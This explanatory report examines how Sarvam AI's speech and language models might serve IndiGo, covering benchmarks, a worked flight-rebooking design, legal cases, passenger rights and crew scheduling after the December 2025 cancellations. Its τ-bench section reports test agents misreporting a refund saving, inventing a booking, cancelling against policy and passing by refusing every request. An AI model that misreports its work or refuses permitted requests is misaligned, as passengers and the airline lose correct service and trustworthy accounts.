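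*Voice of India* is also an imperfect guide to an airline's calls. Its speakers talked to each other about everyday subjects and seldom had reason to spell out a code. The researchers discarded the recordings with the worst sound, which an airline cannot do with its callers, but they also favoured clips with rare words, which probably made the test harder. English is not among the 15 languages, although many IndiGo passengers would use it. Sarvam tested Saaras v3 separately on 9.6 hours of Indian English from 117 people and reported that it handled their accents well.

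Saaras v3 scored only 0.161 out of 1 in Humyn Labs' *BRIDGE Report*, which measured whether systems keep the English words in Indian speech in English spelling. A model from the American company Deepgram scored 0.906. By default, Saaras writes English words in the script of the surrounding language, and the test gives no credit for that. This could still cause trouble if IndiGo's software searched transcripts for "refund" in Latin letters, but Saaras has a "codemix" setting that leaves English words in English. Deepgram's model had an error rate of 66.4% in Tamil in Josh Talks' results.

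Competitors are also improving. In October 2026 Chariot, an Indian laboratory founded by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, announced a real-time speech model. According to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026), Chariot said its own tests in ten Indian languages showed that the model was more accurate than every rival tested, including systems that receive the whole recording before they start transcribing.

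All the Saaras results here are for versions older than v4, which Sarvam AI added in July and has since made the default. Saaras v4 supports English accents from outside India. Sarvam's developer guide does not include error rates for it. Faisal reported that the speech models Sarvam promised on 22 November were due within two weeks, so v4 may soon be out of date as well.

### The synthetic voice

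A text-to-speech model has to infer how to pronounce the language model's output. IndiGo's flight numbers begin with "6E", and a caller needs to hear "six E" followed by the digits, in a language that suits the rest of the sentence. Times and rupee amounts cause similar problems. A passenger on the phone can't check a screen, so a badly read departure time can do as much harm as a wrong one.

The evidence is thinner for Bulbul than for Saaras. In February 2026, Republic World (2026) reported that in outside listening studies, listeners preferred Bulbul V3 most and it had the lowest error rates. It also did well in tests of numbers and names, according to the report. Callers no longer hear that version, because Sarvam AI required customers to move their voice agents to Bulbul V4 by 30 November, after extending the original deadline by 20 days. An airline using the service would have to recheck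 how it says fares, city names and flight numbers after each version change.

In February, Bulbul could generate speech in only half of the 22 Indian languages that Saaras recognized. The agent could therefore recognize a passenger's question in Maithili but would have to answer aloud in Hindi or another supported language.

### Sarvam's usage figures

Sarvam has extensive experience with real callers. It handles 2 million conversations a day, and in June 2026 it reported that it was transcribing over 500,000 hours of audio a month. It also said that its voice agents had collected information from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry, and that the insurer's calling campaign had "supported" renewals for 45 million policyholders.

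These figures measure volume, not whether the calls helped anyone. Sarvam did not report how many of the 45 million policyholders answered the phone, or how many renewed because of the call. The first two figures suggest that most conversations are very short. Two million conversations a day is about 60 million a month, and 500,000 hours of audio is 30 million minutes, so the average is 30 seconds even if all the audio came from those conversations. Usage had recently doubled, so the audio total may come from a period with half as many conversations, but the average would still be only one minute. Some conversations were presumably text messages, or calls that people ended after a few words.

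In a renewal campaign, the insurer chooses the subject and the agent can follow a script. Passengers who call IndiGo choose the subject themselves, and they often call from a noisy airport.

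## AI agents in airline customer service

A passenger who phones about a cancelled flight usually wants another flight, so an AI agent has to change the booking as well as understand the request. Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated airline requests since 2024, and the best now complete about four-fifths of them. IndiGo has offered passengers a chatbot since 2023, but it does not appear to have named any passenger service that uses Sarvam's technology.

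### Moving a cancelled flight

Suppose IndiGo cancels tomorrow's 7 a.m. flight from Delhi to Patna. At 8 p.m. a passenger phones and says, "Put us on the evening flight instead." Her booking covers herself and her father and includes a flight home on Sunday. This section describes one way an airline could build an agent to handle her call. Several of the errors it discusses come from τ-bench, a set of tests in which AI agents serve simulated customers.

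The AI agent first has to establish who is calling. A booking reference and a surname are weak proof, because both appear on boarding passes that people photograph or throw away. The agent can instead send a one-time code to the phone number in the booking and ask the caller to type it on the keypad, which also avoids speech recognition errors when callers spell things aloud. If a travel agency entered its own number when it made the booking, the code will go to the agency, and an employee will have to take over the call.

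Next, the agent looks up the booking with a software tool. Weak models sometimes invent the details instead. *τ²-Bench*, a results page from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many firms' models, describes how a small Llama model from Meta handled a request to remove a passenger. It first tried to change a reservation whose number the customer had never given, for a "John Doe" who was not in the data. A booking system can prevent this by letting the agent open only the bookings of the person it has just identified. The same limit protects other passengers if a caller tries to talk the model into revealing their trips.

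The agent must then apply the right rule. Passengers who change their own plans often pay a fee, but when the airline cancels, an Indian passenger can choose another flight or a refund. If the model confused the two cases, it might charge this caller for a change she is entitled to. The booking system can prevent this by checking the flight's status and setting the fee itself.

An airline would do better to write its rebooking rules into ordinary software and use the model to explain them. Leaving the model to work out the rules from manuals is riskier. Sierra, an American company that sells customer-service agents, tested this with 698 documents from an imaginary bank. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model in March 2026 completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed.

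When the agent searches for seats, it has to keep track that "us" means two people. The evening flight may have only one seat left, or another caller may take the last two while the passenger is deciding. The booking system can hold the seats for a few minutes. It can also add a refund to every list of options, so that offering one doesn't depend on the model to include it.

Before changing anything, the agent reads back the plan: both passengers, tomorrow evening, no charge, and no change to Sunday's flight. Callers often say "okay" just to show they are listening, and an agent could mistake that for consent, so the booking system can keep the change as a draft until the passenger presses 1.

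A booking change can go wrong even after the customer has clearly agreed to it. The booking system might complete the change but lose its connection before replying, and an agent that tried again could book a second pair of seats. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each change a unique number that the system accepts only once. The agent also needs a limit on retries. In a run that OpenRouter describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini submitted payments that did not add up to the fare and repeated the same rejected request dozens of times until it reached the test's limit of 200 steps.

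The agent then opens the booking again, compares it with the draft and tells the passenger the result. In another run, GPT-4o mini correctly moved five business-class reservations to economy but told the customer that the saving was $14,965, when it was actually $23,553. A text message that takes its times and amounts directly from the booking record would avoid such mistakes.

The agent may need to hand the call to an employee at any point, for instance if identification fails twice or the passenger disputes a refund. It should pass on the booking, the request and any changes it has made, so that the passenger doesn't have to start again. If the airline tracks callers who phone back within a day or two, it will find some of the calls that the agent wrongly recorded as resolved.

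### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues built the original test, *τ-bench* (2024), at Sierra. Its airline part has 50 tasks and an invented database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database, and a written policy on matters such as baggage, payment and cancellations.

A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions that give the customer's identity, what they want and what they will accept. In one task, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. The customer model phrases its requests differently each time, so an agent can have different conversations about the same task.

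The instructions allow only one correct result for each task, so a program can mark it without reading the whole conversation. It compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a refund amount:

score = database correct (0 or 1) × information correct (0 or 1)

An agent that changes four reservations correctly and gets the fifth wrong scores zero. This strict scoring suits an airline, because a family with one wrong ticket out of five still has a problem.

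The method does not check how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could make a change without asking for consent and still pass. Some tasks require the agent to change nothing because the policy forbids the request, and OpenRouter notes that an agent that refused every request would pass those. An airline would have to test separately whether an agent asks for consent and whether it is too cautious.

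A later version, τ²-bench, added telephone-company tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must sometimes tell the customer what to do instead of doing it itself. Success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026), which describes a newer test of voice agents. An airline agent would face the same difficulty when talking a passenger through online check-in.

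### Results on the airline tasks

The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 35.2% of the airline tasks and 61.2% of similar tasks for an online shop. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 points, because common sense was usually enough, but its airline score fell from about a third to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, apparently because it had made little use of the policy.

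The team also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent entered the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. It took the wrong kind of action in 25% and left part of the request undone in 19%.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a later test of 14 models on the original airline tasks, using the same general-purpose agent software for each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54.0% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 30.0%. Faults in the test explain some of these failures. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks, some because the official answer broke the policy the agent had to follow. On the other 26 tasks, the best agent scored 83.1%.

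In the latest results from OpenRouter, dated 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%. Of the 141 entries, 39 scored 75% or more. Scores for the same model typically vary by two or three points between runs, so the order near the top means little. GPT-5.1 is a year old and no newer model has scored higher, which suggests that some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. For example, the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early, and an agent that gives a saving as "$23,552.50" fails if the program checks for "23553".

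The models differ much more in price than in score. GPT-5.1 cost $0.39 per conversation, or about ₹37. GLM-5.3 Flash, which Sarvam also sells through its Token Factory, scored 75.8% and cost less than one rupee. Over 100 conversations, GPT-5.1 would complete about four more tasks and cost roughly ₹3,600 more, or about ₹850 per additional task. If an employee could take over those calls for ₹50 each, as assumed earlier, the cheaper model would be the better choice. The calculation changes if the cheaper model's failures include wrong bookings that the airline must correct.

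The τ²-bench results Sarvam reported in March are averages across industries, and it has published no separate score for the airline tasks. The averages can't be compared directly with OpenRouter's scores, because results depend on which model plays the customer. The eight tests on which the updated 105B model improved in November may include the airline tasks, but 葉 does not name them. The old model scored 42.6 on those eight, far below its 68.3 on τ²-bench, so they were evidently harder for it or Sarvam ran them differently.

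### Succeeding every time

An airline also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls for other success rates.

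| Success rate for one attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

A passenger who calls once still has a 90% chance of success. The lower figure matters when many passengers make the same request. If eight passengers from the cancelled Patna flight ask to move to the evening flight, there is a 57% chance that the agent will fail at least one of them. If all 180 people on a full aircraft called, it would fail about 18 of them.

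To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 28 ways to choose two runs and 15 ways to choose two successful runs, so pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or 54%.

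An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task, and 90% if the agent always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. GPT-4o was between these extremes on the shop tasks. Its average was 61%, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if its chances were the same on every task. The measured figure was just under 25%, so it must have been fairly reliable at some tasks.

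If an agent consistently fails at one type of request, the airline can send those requests straight to an employee. Random failures are harder to anticipate. GPT-4o mini cancelled a booking against the policy in one of OpenRouter's runs and correctly refused the same request in another. The checks in the booking system are meant for errors like this.

Princeton publishes a separate consistency score for whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, where 1 is perfect. An agent that completed 78.5% of the tasks scored 0.50, while one that completed 32.1% scored 0.69, largely because it kept failing the same tasks. An airline would therefore need to look at both the completion rate and the consistency score.

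### Results for voice agents

Sierra has also run these tests over a simulated telephone line, with synthetic accents, background noise and customers who interrupt. In its March 2026 results, text agents that could reason before answering completed about 85% of the tasks across the airline, shop and telephone-company tests, compared with about 54% for text agents without reasoning. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Identifying the customer was the most common obstacle, because an agent that misheard a name or email address could not open the account.

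Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model released in April 2026. Most of that gain came from the xAI model's ability to reason during the call. Sarvam's conversational model can't do this, so it may do worse on complicated changes, although it will answer sooner.

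The voice tests are only in English and cover only models that take in speech and produce speech directly. Sierra had not yet published a comparison with systems like Sarvam's, which link separate models for speech recognition, language and speech generation. IndiGo would learn more by running the airline tasks itself in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, with its own policy and real recordings of Indian callers.

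### 6Eskai

IndiGo launched its chatbot, 6Eskai, in November 2023. The airline's digital team developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's GPT-4. According to IndiGo, it could answer in ten languages, book tickets, add extras, check passengers in, help them choose seats and transfer them to an employee. It also accepted spoken instructions. The launch announcement did not mention rebooking passengers after a cancellation, though the chatbot may do more now.

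The airline reported that early results showed a 75% reduction in customer service agents' workload, but did not explain how it measured this. Microsoft's *Towards new heights with customer journey*, an undated page for potential customers, gives the same figure only for employees who handled chats, so the workload of those who answered phones may not have changed. *IndiGo and Air India To Use AI For Better Customer Care Services*, published by Entrepreneur India in June 2024, repeats the figure without that limit.

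Microsoft also reports 14 lakh (1.4 million) interactions and more than 750 bookings without human help. If the two figures cover the same period, 6Eskai completed roughly one booking per 1,900 interactions. It therefore mainly answered questions, although IndiGo had promoted it as a new way to buy tickets. Microsoft's page does not give figures for how many questions 6Eskai answered correctly or how many passengers gave up and phoned.

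Air India has reported that its own assistant, AI.g, which it also built with Microsoft, handled 97% of about four million queries without an employee. That figure is the share of queries automated, which can include wrong answers and passengers who gave up. It isn't comparable with IndiGo's 75%, which is the reduction in employees' workload.

IndiGo's website still linked to 6Eskai in 2026. The site also offers Plan B, which lets passengers choose another flight or request a refund if the airline cancels or reschedules theirs. An online form avoids speech recognition errors, so it may already be better than an AI agent for passengers who are comfortable with the website. A voice agent would mainly help people who prefer to phone or who find forms in English difficult.

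### IndiGo's passenger work with Sarvam

IndiGo and Sarvam have not said whether passengers used any of the customer-service applications the companies were testing in August 2026, or whether Sarvam's models are meant to replace GPT-4 in 6Eskai.

The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi also reported the planned link between Sarvam's agents and IndiGo's operational systems. The link could allow the agents to change a passenger's flight instead of only explaining how to do it. It would also make the safeguards in the booking system more important, because an agent's mistake could lead to an incorrect ticket.

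Neetan Chopra, who explained the Sarvam investment for IndiGo, had earlier called 6Eskai a "disruptive innovation" that the airline had created with Microsoft. IndiGo can use both suppliers, perhaps with Sarvam answering phone calls in Indian languages and 6Eskai continuing on the website. Sarvam's advantages in speech would matter most on the phone, while in text chat it would compete with models that score higher on general tests.

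### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on an airline chatbot's mistake comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

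Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and was refused. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

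Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him wrong information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. The link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fares. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, as damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

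The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but failed to submit them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected it. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably a simple scripted one. An airline whose language model made up a policy might find it harder to show it had taken reasonable care, especially if the airline knew from testing that the model tended to guess.

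### Passenger rights in India

India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, requires an airline that cancels a flight to let passengers choose between an alternative flight and a refund. An airline that gives less than 24 hours' notice generally owes compensation as well. The DGCA set this compensation in 2016 at ₹5,000 for a flight of up to one hour, ₹7,500 for one of up to two hours and ₹10,000 for a longer one, or the basic one-way fare plus fuel charge if that is less. Airlines do not owe compensation when the cause was outside their control, such as bad weather.

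The passenger travelling to Patna had at most 11 hours' notice, and her flight takes just under two hours. If the basic fare and fuel charge came to ₹4,500 a person, IndiGo would owe her and her father ₹9,000 in total, unless an exception applied. An agent that guessed the reason was fog could cost them that money. It should take the reason from the airline's operations system, and pass the question to an employee if none is recorded there.

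The DGCA also lets passengers decide whether to accept a refund as credit for future travel. An AI agent that offered only credit, or issued it automatically, would break that rule even if the passenger never complained.

India's Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules of 2020 require consumers buying on a company's own platform to consent through an explicit, affirmative action, and the company may not record consent automatically. This would matter if an AI agent rebooked a passenger on a more expensive flight or tried to sell them a better seat. The rules also require a company to acknowledge a complaint within 48 hours and resolve it within a month.

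Air Canada's argument would probably fail in India too. The Information Technology Act of 2000 treats an automated message as coming from the person or company that had the system programmed. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, negligence in providing a service can count as a deficiency, and passengers can bring a claim where they live. If a Sarvam model gave the wrong advice, IndiGo might be able to recover its costs from Sarvam under their contract, but the passenger could still claim against the airline.

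## AI tools for airline staff and for disrupted flights

IndiGo and Sarvam also listed employee productivity and airline operations as aims of their joint work, but they do not appear to have announced a tool for either. The August reports, including Infrastructure Today's, do not name a product or a group of users. InterGlobe Aviation's *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report* (2026) lists a chatbot through which employees can report breaches of the code of conduct, but does not indicate that Sarvam supplies it.

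An obvious tool for staff would answer their questions using the airline's manuals. Language models suit that task much better than the hardest problem in operations, which is deciding which crews and aircraft should fly after a disruption.

### Answering questions from manuals

Suppose an employee at Patna airport wants to know whether a passenger may pack a power bank in a checked bag. (Airlines normally require power banks to travel in the cabin, where the crew can reach a burning battery.) An assistant could find the answer through retrieval, which works as follows:

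1. Software splits the manuals into passages of a few hundred words and labels each with its manual, section and revision date.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The same model converts the employee's question, and the software finds the passages with the closest lists.
4. The language model receives the question and the best few passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
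5. The model writes an answer that cites the section, and the employee can open the passage to check it.

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on batteries is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on sports equipment is (0, 1). The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The battery passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the sports passage scores 0.6, so the software retrieves the battery passage.

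Retrieval is necessary because the manuals are too long for the model to process at once. At 600 tokens a page, 1,000 pages come to 600,000 tokens, while Sarvam 105B's limit is 128,000.

Sarvam's models could help airline staff use manuals written in English by letting a baggage loader, for example, ask questions in Hindi or Tamil. The embedding model would have to match a Hindi question to the right English passage. If it failed, the language model would receive the wrong text, and Sarvam's earlier models tended to answer when they should have declined. The language model can also misread the right passage.

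The best evidence that such tools help comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 support agents at a software company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained very little. IndiGo has many new staff. Turnover among its permanent employees was 12.2% in the year to March 2026, or about 5,000 people.

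An AI tool's answer can be wrong even when it cites a source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested retrieval-based legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their answers, on 17% to 33% of the questions. Newer models should do better, but an airline would need to measure this error rate on its own manuals. The British airline easyJet introduced a tool called Jetstream in 2024 that lets its control centre and crews search operating manuals, but it does not appear to have published an error rate.

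### Outdated and misread instructions

An answer quoted accurately from a manual can still be wrong, because airlines and manufacturers revise their manuals often and some instructions apply only to certain aircraft. The assistant should therefore search only the current revision for the aircraft in question.

IANS's *DGCA pulls up IndiGo over cargo spillage incident* (2026) reports that ground staff discovered a cargo spill after an IndiGo flight in January 2026. An audit then found that IndiGo staff had departed from standard procedures, including parts of the 2026 rules on dangerous goods, and the Indian regulator sent the airline a warning letter. The report does not attribute the breaches to an outdated manual, but an AI assistant that still retrieved the pre-2026 rules could lead staff into the same breaches.

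Maintenance errors can be more serious. Akila News' *જાળવણીમાં ખામી બદલ DGCA ની લાલ આંખ* (2026) reports that the DGCA fined IndiGo employees a total of ₹375,000 over lapses it found in a July maintenance audit.

In January 2003, an Air Midwest commuter plane crashed on take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. A mechanic had skipped steps in the manual while adjusting the elevator controls, which left the pilots unable to push the nose down far enough. The airline's outdated average passenger weights were also too low, so the crew did not know that the plane was too heavy at the back. An AI assistant that condensed a fifteen-step procedure into ten steps could lead a mechanic to make a similar omission. For maintenance, it should show the original text without a summary.

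### Assigning crews to flights

An airline has to give every flight a crew without breaking the limits on working hours and rest. A duty is a sequence of flights that one crew can legally work. The planner's task is to choose the cheapest set of duties that covers every flight exactly once:

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Here cⱼ is the cost of duty j, and xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that duty and 0 if it does not. For each flight, the x values of all the duties that include it must add up to 1, so that the flight has exactly one crew.

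The table shows four imaginary return trips from Delhi, each consisting of two flights. The costs are also imaginary.

| Trip | Leaves Delhi | Returns | Landings after midnight | Cost with its own crew, ₹ thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patna | 20:30 | 00:30 | 1 | 30 |
| Jaipur | 21:45 | 00:15 | 1 | 24 |
| Amritsar | 01:00 | 03:50 | 2 | 26 |
| Lucknow | 01:15 | 04:05 | 2 | 26 |

A crew can also fly one of the first two trips and then one of the last two. Jaipur and Amritsar cost 36,000 rupees, Jaipur and Lucknow 38,000, Patna and Amritsar 42,000, and Patna and Lucknow 50,000. The Patna and Lucknow duty is the longest and includes overtime.

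There are seven possible plans. Four separate crews cost 106. Plans with one combined duty and two separate crews cost between 92 and 100. The other two plans need only two crews. A planner who started with the cheapest combined duty, Jaipur and Amritsar, would have to pair Patna with Lucknow, for a total of 86. The cheapest plan pairs Patna with Amritsar and Jaipur with Lucknow, for a total of 80.

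Listing every plan soon becomes impossible as the number of trips grows. Just 40 early trips and 40 late ones can be paired in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, and IndiGo has more than 2,000 flights a day.

Optimization software, called a solver, avoids most of this work by giving each trip a price. Starting from the plan that costs 86, it might price Patna at 27, Lucknow at 23, and Jaipur and Amritsar at 18 each, so that the prices in each of the plan's duties add up to that duty's cost. The solver then looks for an unused duty that costs less than the combined price of its trips. Patna and Amritsar are priced at 45 together but cost 42 as a duty, and Jaipur and Lucknow are priced at 41 but cost 38. Switching to these two duties saves 6 and gives the best plan. When no such duty remains, the solver has nearly finished, though it may still have to search further for a plan that uses only whole duties.

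The cheapest plan is fragile because it gives the Patna crew only 30 minutes before the Amritsar flight. If crews need 25 minutes between trips, a 15-minute delay from Patna also delays the Amritsar flight. The plan that costs 86 leaves 45 minutes in both duties, so the next flight would still leave on time. A solver will choose the tighter plan unless the airline includes the cost of likely delays.

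Stricter rules can remove the cheap plans. Each combined duty has three landings after midnight, so a limit of six such landings allows all four duties and a limit of two allows none. The airline then needs four crews instead of two, and no solver can find a cheaper legal plan. The effect on a real airline is much smaller because most of its flights are during the day.

### Recovering from a disruption

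After a disruption, the airline has to solve the problem again with crews and aircraft in the wrong places. It may not be able to cover every flight, so the solver adds a variable for cancelling each one. Each flight must then either have one crew or be cancelled.

Suppose each of the four trips needs its own crew, but only three crews are available. Suppose also that cancelling a trip, including refunds and rebooking, costs ₹300,000 for Patna, ₹200,000 for Jaipur, ₹250,000 for Lucknow and ₹150,000 for Amritsar. Cancelling Amritsar gives the lowest total, which in thousands of rupees is 106 − 26 + 150 = 230. Cancelling Jaipur is the next best choice, with a total of 282.

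Airlines also need a plan for their aircraft. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) uses a time-space network, in which each point is an airport at a particular time and each line is a flight or a wait on the ground. An aircraft's schedule for the day is a path through the network, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of paths.

Researchers concentrated on aircraft because aircraft were traditionally an airline's scarcest resource, according to *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025). The paper describes recovery as far more complex when crews are included. The best plan for the aircraft may, for example, leave a plane in Patna with no crew that can legally fly it. Some earlier researchers solved the aircraft and crew problems one after the other, or alternated between them.

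### What a language model can add

A solver needs exact data, but much of the information in a crisis arrives as messages. A captain might write, "Stuck in traffic, 40 minutes late, can't do the second sector." A language model could work out the captain's new reporting time and identify the flight that needs another captain. It could then run the solver, explain the two best plans to a controller, and draft messages to crews and passengers.

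Ambiguous messages are a risk. "Can't fly after two" could mean after two o'clock or after two flights, so the controller should confirm any interpretation that changes a roster.

Published trials of language models in airline crew recovery are hard to find, so the closest measurements come from studies of delivery vehicles. In *From Words to Routes* (2024), Huang, Shi and Sukhatme asked GPT-4 to write programs that planned routes from plain descriptions. The plans obeyed the constraints 56% of the time and were optimal 40% of the time. In *ARS* (2025), Li and colleagues used a language model only to write the code that checked the constraints, and a conventional algorithm searched for the routes. This system solved about 92% of a set of common routing problems. The two studies used different tests, so comparing their results does not show how much the second design helps.

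*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) also cites work on transit timetables, taxi dispatching and metro passengers' responses to delays. These tasks resemble parts of an airline's recovery from disrupted flights, but they lack the detailed rest rules that make crew recovery difficult.

Today's models would write better programs than GPT-4 did. An airline still has no reason to rely on a model to judge whether a crew's duty period is legal, because ordinary software can check the hours and landings exactly. A model also shouldn't decide on its own whether a tired pilot can continue or which passengers lose their flight.

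### The cancellations of December 2025

IndiGo's recent history shows the value of good crew planning. Between 3 and 5 December 2025, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. The civil aviation minister, Kinjarapu Rammohan Naidu, told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* (2025) that the airline operated 706 flights on 5 December, the worst day. That was about a third of its usual number. Some of the cancellations were deliberate. Pieter Elbers, then chief executive, said IndiGo was rebooting its schedule to get crews and aircraft back into position.

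The trouble followed new limits on pilots' working hours, known as flight duty time limitations (FDTL). The regulator published them in early 2024, according to The Wire (2026), and introduced them in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. The main changes were to raise weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours, widen the definition of night duty, and cut the limit on night landings from six a week to two, according to Infinity Compliance's *IndiGo hit with record ₹22 crore fine for Dec chaos* (2026), a repost of a Hindustan Times report.

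Naidu told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government it would comply and was ready for its winter schedule. IndiGo's chairman, Vikram Singh Mehta, admitted failures but denied that the airline had engineered the crisis to influence the rules, according to Skift's *IndiGo Chairman Admits Failures, Rejects Claims Airline ‘Engineered’ Meltdown*.

A four-member DGCA committee investigated and blamed the disruptions on "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the rules, weaknesses in management and "deficiencies in system software support", as quoted in The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026). IndiGo had stretched its rosters towards the maximum duty periods. It also relied heavily on dead-heading (flying crew as passengers to where they are needed) and tail swaps (changing the aircraft assigned to a flight). Both make a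 schedule more efficient but allow one late aircraft to disrupt several others.

The penalties came to ₹22.2 crore, according to InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). The DGCA fined IndiGo ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) for each of six violations and for each of the 68 days the airline failed to comply fully with the new limits. It also cautioned Elbers, who resigned in March 2026, warned five other managers, and ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from operational duties.

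The fine was 0.31% of the airline's profit for the year to March 2025. Refunds cost far more, at over ₹750 crore by the time of Naidu's statement. The DGCA also cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10%.

### Staffing or software

Official figures seem to conflict on whether IndiGo had enough pilots. The airline was 65 captains short of what the new rules required, according to Scroll's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions*. But *What caused IndiGo Crisis?* cites a separate DGCA review in which IndiGo had 4,575 pilots for 307 Airbus aircraft, 891 more than it needed.

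Both can be true. The review's requirement of 3,684 pilots is exactly 12 per aircraft, so it was probably based on a standard ratio. An airline could meet that ratio and still not have enough captains, or enough pilots who can legally work its scheduled night flights.

The shortage of captains directly accounted for only a small part of the collapse. If half of IndiGo's 4,575 pilots were captains, each commanded an average of slightly less than one of its roughly 2,000 daily flights, counting days off. Another 65 captains would have covered about 60 flights a day, but IndiGo cancelled an average of 836 a day. Most of the cancellations therefore happened because the shortage spread through rosters with little spare time.

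Hiring may still have been too slow. IndiGo added 18,000 flights but only 330 pilots in the year to March 2026, according to Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026). Those flights, about 49 a day, would have needed roughly 110 more pilots at the old rate. The longer weekly rest also cut the hours available for work from 132 to 120 a week. An airline that used every available hour would need 10% more pilots to compensate, or about 460. The true number is lower because pilots often rest for longer than the minimum, but it could easily have taken up the remaining 220 or so new pilots.

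Better planning software could have exposed the problem months earlier. The airline's network planning and crew scheduling systems did not sufficiently account for the new limits, according to ThePrint's *IndiGo fined Rs 22 cr by DGCA over December flight disruption chaos* (2026). Checking the winter schedule against the November rules with a solver would have shown which flights had no crew legally able to operate them. This check needs accurate data and a conventional solver, and a language model would add little.

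Managers would still have had to act on the result by hiring captains, training them in time or scheduling fewer flights. Onmanorama (2025) reports that the DGCA had already warned IndiGo repeatedly to prepare. The thin margins were also a management choice, since a solver set to maximize crew use leaves little spare time.

Once the crisis began, better recovery software could have reduced the harm. ThePrint reports that IndiGo made several cancellations at short notice, which crowded the airports. A solver could have found a smaller schedule that the available crews could fly, and the airline could have cancelled the other flights before passengers left home. Language models could not have fixed the shortage of captains, but they could have helped by sorting messages from crews and answering passengers' questions.

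*IndiGo International Expansion* (अंशु, 2026) reports that IndiGo is improving its systems and processes. The airline has since also offered commitments to the Competition Commission of India, which is investigating whether it abused its market dominance during the crisis. According to IANS's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026), a crisis group would meet online within 15 minutes of a large disruption and in the command centre within an hour. Software that produced a reliable list of available crews in those first minutes would be valuable to this group.

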